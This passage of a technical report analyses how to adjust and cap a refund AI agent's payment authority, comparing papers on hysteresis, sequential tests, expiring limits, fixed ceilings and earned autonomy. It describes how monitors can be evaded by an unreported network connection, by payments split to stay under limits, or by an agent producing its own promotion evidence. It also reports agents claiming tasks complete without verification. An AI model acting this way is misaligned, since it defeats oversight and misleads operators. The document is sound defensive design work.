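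*Eureka* (2026) recommends hysteresis for an AI system that switches between two ways of organising its work, because with a single threshold, small estimation errors could make it switch back and forth. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a gap between thresholds guarantees a minimum time between switches. The proof applies to a score that changes continuously and so needs time to cross the gap. The retailer's monthly count can fall from 10 to three in one step, so the retailer has to set any minimum time itself.

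### Minimum times and minimum evidence

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, gives a formula from control theory for the average time between switches that a hysteresis rule produces:

τ = ln(1 + h) / (2λm)

Here h is the improvement required before a switch, λ is how quickly the controller discounts old performance, and m is the number of settings available to it. With h at 10%, λ at 0.0005 per second and m at 8, τ is about 12 seconds. Goujon warns that the formula is specific to one kind of controller and that no one has shown that its assumptions hold for AI agents. He also points out that correcting too late can make a swing larger.

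*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, has four levels of autonomy. It recommends at least three work cycles at the lowest level before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. A team demotes the system immediately after a critical error, or when its error rate exceeds the threshold for two cycles in a row.

The table compares several rules for the refund agent, including one adapted from *HAIF*. The second and third columns assume a constant error rate of 2.5%. The last column gives the average number of monthly checks before the limit falls if the error rate doubles.

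| Rule | Months between changes | Share of time at $50 | Checks before the limit falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cases: lower at 6 errors, restore at 5 | 2.1 | 38% | 1.1 |
| Same thresholds, but at least three months at $50 | 3.1 | 58% | 1.1 |
| Lower after two months in a row above 5 errors, restore after three in a row at 5 or fewer | 9.0 | 48% | 2.2 |
| 200 cases: lower at 10, restore at 3 | 18.6 | 10% | 1.8 |
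| Same thresholds, but at least three months at $50 | 19.6 | 15% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 cases: lower at 36, restore at 25 | 24.7 | 4% | 1.0 |

With a single threshold, a minimum time at $50 makes the limit steadier mainly by keeping a healthy agent restricted for longer. The rule with 1,000 cases does best on all three measures, but it takes 83 hours of scoring a month instead of 17. Most of the other rules take less scoring time but lead to more unnecessary restrictions or slower responses.

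### Checking every day

The retailer may want to catch a bad update before the end of the month. But if it applies an ordinary test at the 5% level to the accumulated results 10 times, its chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. A sequential test accounts for repeated checks, so the retailer can check the results as often as it likes.

One simple version starts with a score of 1. The retailer multiplies the score by 2 (5% divided by 2.5%) for each harmful error and by 0.974 (95% divided by 97.5%) for each correct decision. If the cases are independent and the true error rate is 2.5% or lower, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The retailer can lower the limit as soon as the score reaches 20.

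If the true rate is 5%, the score takes 300 to 370 cases on average to reach 20. At 200 cases a month, the rule that lowers the limit at 10 errors is about as fast, but it has a 31% chance of restricting a healthy agent at least once in a year.

The sequential test is slower to raise an alarm after a good record. After a year at a 2.5% error rate, the score will typically be so low that detecting a later doubling of that rate takes about 1,900 extra cases. The retailer should therefore restart the test with each new version and at regular intervals, accepting up to a 5% chance of a false alarm each time.

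### Quick reduction and slow restoration

Many proposals make it easier to reduce an agent's authority than to increase it. Under Goujon's scheme, one authorised person can tighten a policy immediately, but loosening it takes two signatures and a minimum wait. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent needs evidence of competence and a recorded human approval to gain autonomy in a skill, and loses that autonomy automatically if quality drops. Making authority easier to reduce is reasonable when a wrongful payment costs more than a delayed one, but staff have more requests to handle after every false alarm.

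Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested one such rule in a simulation. They combined trust, stability and risk into a score that determined which of six levels of authority an agent could have. If the score fell by more than 0.10 in one step, the agent immediately dropped to the level its score supported. To rise one level, the agent needed three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the next threshold.

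In 100 simulated runs with a sudden deterioration, this rule reduced authority immediately, while a symmetric rule took two steps. It also first increased authority sooner, after 10.7 steps instead of 17.1, but more of its increases came while the agent's trust score was still below 0.60.

When Shihab and colleagues spread the same deterioration over 5 to 20 steps, the rule almost never triggered, because the score rarely fell by 0.10 at once. The agents had more authority than their scores supported for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps in the deterioration period, versus about 10 under the symmetric rule. An operator should therefore reduce authority when performance is below an absolute standard, as well as when it drops suddenly.

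A reduced limit also has to apply to actions already under way. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that numbers each version of an agent's authority and checks the number again just before an action takes effect. If the refund agent approves a $180 payment under version 41, and the retailer cuts the limit to $50 in version 42 while the payment is still queued, the system rejects the payment and requires a new decision.

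### Limits that expire

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving an agent a small amount of permanent authority and lending it more for a fixed period. The owner caps how much it can borrow. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, and when the loan expires, the agent returns to its permanent level. The refund agent could have a permanent limit of $50 and borrow authority to pay up to $200 for two weeks, much as Srivastava approved a restricted pilot for 30 days.

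An expiry date keeps an exception from becoming permanent just because everyone forgot about it, but someone then has to renew the exception on time. If 4,000 of the agent's 10,000 monthly requests are for more than $50, a missed renewal sends about 133 requests a day to staff even if the agent is working well. The retailer should therefore schedule the review for before the expiry date. It should not let an emergency reduction expire automatically, because the problem may still exist when the date arrives.

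Parkinson and colleagues also forbid certain combinations of authority outright, such as letting one agent receive untrusted input, see sensitive data and change something outside itself. The refund agent does all three, since it reads customers' messages, opens their accounts and sends money. The retailer would have to divide the work between separate agents or choose a different prohibition.

### A fixed outer ceiling

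These rules all determine when a limit should move. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (July 2026), Zhang and Zhang asked which boundary should never move, and when an approval stops applying because the agent has changed.

In their model, each approval fixes an outer ceiling, called B, which is the set of effects the agent may ever produce under that approval. The agent's active authority, P, is the part of B that it may use now. If the system proposes a new level of authority, the monitor keeps only what lies within B:

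P = proposed authority ∩ B

The system can always reduce its current limit, P. It can raise P only if it has the evidence that the approval requires, and only up to the maximum, B, which only a new approval from the user can change. If the refund agent's B is $200 per order and its current limit is $50, good results might raise the limit to $200, but raising it to $300 would require a new approval, however good the results.

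Each approval also lists the kinds of change after which it remains valid. For the refund agent, the list might include corrections to its reply templates but not a new model. After any other kind of change, the monitor suspends the approval before the next protected action, even if the agent is well below its ceiling. Otherwise, the retailer would be relying on an approval it gave to a different system.

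Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to the agent cannot produce protected effects outside the ceilings users have approved. The theorem has four assumptions:

- Every protected effect, such as a payment, has to pass through the monitor.
- The request that the monitor approves covers everything the action will actually do.
- All active authority, including any that the agent delegates to another agent, lies within a ceiling that a user approved.
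- The agent cannot control the monitor.

The proof is that an action's effects lie within its request, the request lies within P, and P lies within B, so the effects lie within B. The third assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, but a longer version of the theorem derives it from B and the rules for delegation.

The second assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. Zhang and Zhang describe an agent whose software gains a network connection that isn't reported to the monitor. The agent asks to run a local test, the monitor approves, and the test sends its output to an outside server. Similarly, if the retailer's payment tool started adding a $20 voucher to every refund, a $200 request would cost $220.

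The theorem also limits individual effects, not their combined result. To stop an agent from splitting a large refund into several permitted payments, the retailer has to define the limit per order or per customer, or add a total budget. Zhang and Zhang give no general method for choosing B, and they have not measured how often their scheme would suspend harmless changes.

### Should good performance raise the ceiling?

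In an earned-autonomy scheme, an agent that performs well gets more authority. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes five levels for agents that run computer networks, from suggesting actions to improving their own procedures. An agent moves up after staying above every performance threshold for a minimum period, and it can be demoted if humans repeatedly override it.

The case for this approach is that any limit set before launch is partly a guess. After a year of correct refunds, the retailer knows much more about the agent. If the agent could safely pay $400, keeping its limit at $200 wastes staff time and makes customers wait. Raising the limit gradually also exposes the retailer to less risk than starting with a high one.

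Zhang and Zhang accept gradual promotion below a fixed ceiling, but object to letting performance raise the ceiling. A good record shows that an agent is competent at its usual work, not that it can resist a clever fraudster. The agent may also have produced some of the evidence for its own promotion. They show that if an agent can generate everything it needs to climb every level, the only limit that can be guaranteed is the top level, whatever its current level. If the refund agent could earn permission to make unlimited payments, an operator who cares about the worst case would have to treat it as unlimited even while its limit is $50.

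*Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026), a study of 45 working sessions with real coding agents, supports their concern about self-produced evidence. It found that 57.8% of the tasks that agents marked complete after editing code had no verification between the edit and the claim. The work may still have been correct, but a promotion rule that counted completed tasks would have counted many unsupported claims.

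The two approaches are closer when a person must approve each promotion, as in *The Digital Apprentice*. That approval could count as a new grant in Zhang and Zhang's sense, provided the person relies on evidence that the agent could not produce or select. For the retailer, that evidence could include customer complaints, tests by outsiders and staff scores for randomly chosen decisions. The limit could then move between $50 and $200 based on performance, while the finance department would decide at a scheduled review whether to raise the outer ceiling.

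### What should run in the meantime?

The retailer can suspend the agent, reduce its limit or keep the old model in service while it tests the new one.

Suspending the agent gives the strongest protection. When a supplier changes a model, Narayanan and Nagaraj choose suspension, which is also the response listed in the UK government's draft table. But the retailer's four reviewers can't keep up without the agent, so a long suspension would delay legitimate refunds and leave the reviewers no time for the scoring needed to lift it.

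With a $50 limit, staff would handle only the 133 larger requests a day, which takes about 22 of their 32 working hours. The agent would decide the roughly 200 smaller ones. If its error rate on these had risen to 4%, it would make about 112 harmful errors in two weeks, costing the retailer up to $5,600. The retailer can work out this loss in advance and decide whether it is acceptable. But a lower payment limit would not stop the agent from revealing a customer's address, so other harms need their own restrictions.

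Keeping the old model in service is usually best if it still works, because the retailer already has evidence about it and customers notice no change. This isn't possible if the supplier has replaced it, and it's a poor choice if the old model caused the incident. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, recommend checking that the old version still works with its model, prompt and tools before any new version takes over. They also warn that a non-inferiority test can leave a learning system deadlocked. The retailer should therefore set a date by which it will approve the new model, reject it or pay for a larger test.

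Companies have used suspension and reversion on real systems, as OpenAI did after its incidents, but to respond to problems rather than to compare remedies. Engineers have long used hysteresis and minimum times in control systems, as *Eureka* points out, but the evidence for using them to set AI agents' permissions is much weaker. Shihab and colleagues used simulated data, and Shajari tested reductions and recoveries in controlled trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The schemes from Goujon, Parkinson and colleagues, and Zhang and Zhang are proposals without measured results.

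### A timetable for the refund agent

This timetable is for cases where the supplier gives notice and the old model remains available. Day 1 is when the new model begins its shadow run.

| Days | Model serving customers | New model's limit | Work | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 | Old | None | Set the pass marks, outer ceiling and expiry dates; test the return to the old version | Finance department approves the plan |
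| 1–9 | Old | Cannot pay | Shadow run on 2,700 requests; check the monitor on stored cases | Monitor flags about 1% of harmless requests and catches at least 70% of harmful ones |
| 10–17 | Old | Cannot pay | Score the recent requests and the anchor cases | Less than one point worse than the previous and original versions; error rate below 3%; no address disclosed |
| 18–31 | New model takes 5% | $50 | Staff check every decision and pay the larger refunds | No serious new fault; sequential test stays below 20 |
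| 32–45 | New model takes 25% | $50 | Same checks | Same conditions |
| 46–59 | New model takes 25% | $200, expiring on day 59 | Staff check every refund above $50 | Same conditions, followed by a signed renewal |
| From 60 | New model takes 100% | $200 | Monthly check of 1,000 cases; old version stays ready for another month | Lower the limit at 36 errors, restore it at 25 or fewer |

The scoring on days 10 to 17 takes about 248 hours, which four people can finish in eight days. In the first live stage, the new model decides about 10 small requests a day, so its wrong payments can total at most $500 a day. If its true error rate is 5%, the average number of cases the sequential test needs will have arrived by the second day of the 25% stage. The retailer raises the limit and the share of traffic on different dates, so that if something goes wrong, it knows which change to examine first.

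If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the retailer has to pause the agent first. It can then test the new model on the anchor cases, which takes about 23 hours of scoring if 90% of the new model's decisions match the old model's. A three-day pause would leave a backlog of about 550 requests. If the new model passes, the agent can resume with a $50 limit and clear the small requests. Staff can use their 10 spare hours a day to clear the larger requests and then score 2,700 recent decisions. The agent could have its $200 limit back, with an expiry date, after about 30 days.
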